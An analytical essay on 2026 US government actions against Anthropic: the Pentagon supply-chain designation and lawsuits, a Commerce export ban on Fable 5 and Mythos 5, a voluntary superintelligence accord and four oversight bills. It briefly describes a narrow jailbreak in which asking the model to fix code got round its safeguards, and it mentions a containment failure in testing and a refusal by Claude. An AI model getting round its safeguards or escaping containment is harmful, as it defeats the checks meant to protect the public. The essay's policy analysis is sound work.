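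On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted an instruction to label the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither post cited any legal authority. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March under both a section of military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from contracts and subcontracts.

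Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the procurement-law designation on 26 March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she found evidence the department was punishing the company for criticising it in the press. In August she ruled that this designation was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

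Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", and did not require evidence of malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

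The majority was right that an army needs to know whether its systems will work, and that a company able to retrain a model has unusual influence over the customer, but these are mainly reasons to buy from another company. OpenAI had already agreed to a contract allowing "all lawful purposes". Barring contractors from using Claude makes sense if it would otherwise end up inside a weapons system, but much less sense for their paperwork. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects disputes over whether the ban covers such work.

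The government's conduct also weakened its case. It kept using a version of Claude after the designation, though the court considered that use limited. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, by early June the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese networks.

In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, their brief argues that Hegseth announced his conclusion before doing the required review and supplied the reasons afterwards. His post came four days before the formal determination, which supports their account of the sequence, but he could still have had good grounds for the decision. The officials also warn that AI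 companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The FASCSA designation still binds defence contractors (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), so the victory in California has brought them little relief.

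### A voluntary framework

While the Pentagon was shutting Anthropic out, other officials wanted earlier access to models like Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed them in April. The White House drafted an executive order giving the government time to examine such models before release. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune (2026).

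He signed a milder order on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit a 30-day review around their other preparations without delaying a release.

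A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models the framework covered. The government would also help choose the trusted partners that received a model early, but the order gave no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. Companies would therefore be volunteering without knowing the threshold for coverage, and officials could favour whichever partners they liked. A clause quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* states that the order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

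### The export order of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found they could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance the model also wrote code demonstrating a vulnerability, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. The government reviewed the researchers' report and imposed the requirement in response.

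Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Business Standard reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

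The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, finds his use of them new in several ways.

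Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The Biden administration's withdrawn rule had covered model weights, which a foreign buyer or thief could take. Fable's users received no weights, only answers to requests they sent to computers that Anthropic controlled. The department had long advised that remote use was not an export, so the order raised the same legal doubt as the later rule on rented computing power.

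The regulation on military intelligence also applies to a list of countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person, so a Canadian accountant needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this mismatch odd and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities were some public evidence of the risk, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it.

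On 18 June, members of the House wrote to Commerce to ask for the factual basis of the order and whether the department had followed the steps that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Those steps include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

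### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government could make a serious argument for acting. Fable was Mythos with safeguards, so a way around the safeguards might give anyone with an account the hacking abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, who saw a copy. If officials believed that, waiting for a public rule would have left the workaround available for months.

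A senior official gave another reason two days later. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, which the official said had damaged trust. If officials had asked for a repair and the company had refused, they had tried a milder measure and it had failed. The case for a worldwide restriction was much weaker if they simply disliked the company's attitude. The two sides' public statements do not establish which happened.

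Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

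Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. It did not think any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive, watch for attacks and shut them down. It argued that if one narrow failure justified recalling a product, no frontier company could release anything. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

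Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. It had recently been valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. Even so, its best argument is the comparison with GPT-5.5, because anyone who has the Amazon report can check it. If the comparison is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could get the same help elsewhere that evening. But one unimpressive demonstration doesn't prove that the method could never produce anything worse, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a broad jailbreak eventually.

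### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

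On the same day, OpenAI announced a restricted release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to the government and, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks and said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

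Officials apparently got this result without having to order it. The voluntary framework was still unfinished, and the executive order stated that it did not require government clearance. But OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products in one evening, so a request from the same government would have been hard to refuse. Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access to their models whether or not any law required it.

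Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. He announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although the executive order had said the government would not require approval.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added new safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers identified, though neither the company nor Commerce gave details when the controls ended. As a result, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Within days, some users complained that Fable had got worse. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

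### Whether the order was worth it

The order took a model away from foreign users on the day officials decided to act, which no ordinary rule could have done. That speed might have been essential against an attack already in progress, but it also caused most of the collateral damage. With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify some customers and keep serving them.

The measure was also far broader than the stated danger. Officials feared military intelligence services in a few countries, but everyone lost access to the models, including American companies. The inclusion of Mythos 5 is the hardest part to explain, because the safeguards the researchers had defeated were Fable's, and organisations were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Commerce's decision to restore Mythos first suggests that officials came to see this problem.

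The eventual remedy was much narrower than the order. If sending risky coding requests to an older model was enough to satisfy the government on 30 June, Commerce could have demanded something similar on 12 June and kept the ban in reserve. Officials have not publicly shown that the ban met Floyd's requirement that a measure be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. If they could document the charge of recklessness, that would help their case most.

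Officials gave reasons that outsiders could not test. Lutnick named a risk and cited the law without describing the evidence. Some details may have been too dangerous to publish, since others could copy a working jailbreak. Officials could still have given Anthropic a full written account and told the public what standard Fable had failed and what would bring it back.

Court review was too slow to help with the export order, which lasted only 18 days. Even in the Pentagon case, where Judge Lin acted quickly, her first injunction came 23 days after the formal determination. A government can therefore impose a short ban, get the changes it wants and lift the ban before a judge decides whether it had the power to impose it. Instead of getting a ruling on the export order, Anthropic negotiated while its products were switched off. The Pentagon case shows that a longer measure does get a hearing,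 although one of the two courts deferred heavily to the government.

The gain in safety is the hardest thing to measure. Fable came back with stronger protection against at least one method of misuse, but the improvement was probably modest if other models could already do what the researchers had made Fable do. Anthropic also committed to working with the government on how to assess such problems. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes the company as wanting a consistent way for the whole industry to assess and fix jailbreaks. That could improve safety more than the repair to one model. The order did nothing about dangers inside laboratories, such as the containment failure behind July's Hugging Face break-in.

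Several facts that would help to judge the order are secret or disputed, including the full Amazon report, whatever intelligence officials had about Chinese or Russian interest in the models, and the advice that different agencies gave. The Cairo Review raises the possibility of classified evidence that Chinese actors had obtained some access to Mythos's abilities, but considers it unlikely to have been the main cause of the order. Such evidence could make the order look prudent, but the public record alone supports a targeted repair much better than a worldwide ban. Even full disclosure could not show how many attacks, if any, the ban prevented.

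### The September accord and the SI Force

After the summer the administration moved back towards voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

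- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

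On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The new term applies regardless of what a system can do, so a chatbot that helps people find government services now has the same name as a machine that outperforms every human expert. Officials also had 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted a definition that broad, the term would be useless for deciding when special powers apply.

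Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the start of February 2027. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had represented the Pentagon's side against Anthropic. Two of the four come from the security establishment, so the force is neither purely civilian nor purely military.

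The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met the administration's task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also meet by the end of January. The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards, and the companies they audit will hire them. Even so, an auditor who monitored the company continuously might have caught Fable's problem before it became an emergency, and could have given officials a second opinion on how serious it was.

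### Four bills in Congress

Legislation could supply what the June order lacked, especially a published standard and a way to appeal. By early December there were four main proposals to let the government stop a dangerous system. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give its powers to Homeland Security. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) give further details.

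| Bill | Department | Power to stop a system | Who checks the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Emergency order against development, release or internal use that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | No release of an advanced model without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce | Order blocking an unacceptably dangerous release, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
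| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident | The company reports incidents within 15 days |

Leicht prefers civilian oversight, which is a reason to choose Commerce over Homeland Security, but Commerce sent the letter of 12 June. The choice of department probably matters less than what the law requires the department's head to prove, and to whom.

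The bills would have treated the Fable case differently. Under FRONTIER, Lutnick would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws would have been unlikely to qualify. MONITOR would have required approval before Fable's release, but this might not have prevented the problem, since government testers had already attacked the safeguards and missed the jailbreak. The Kill Switch Act would have given the government no power, because no catastrophe had occurred. SAFE AI would have left the most to the commerce secretary's judgement.

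Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the break-in that inspired it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Defying an emergency order under the bill could cost a company $20 million a day.

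SAFE AI goes furthest in addressing concerns about superintelligence. The regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. Officials could therefore halt a model well before they had most of the standards and testing arrangements that ought to guide that decision.

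None of the four had become law by 4 December. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some Republicans also want limits, but legislators have not agreed on which ideas to adopt or whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has objected to anything that might slow the industry, although his Commerce Department stopped two of the industry's leading products in one evening.
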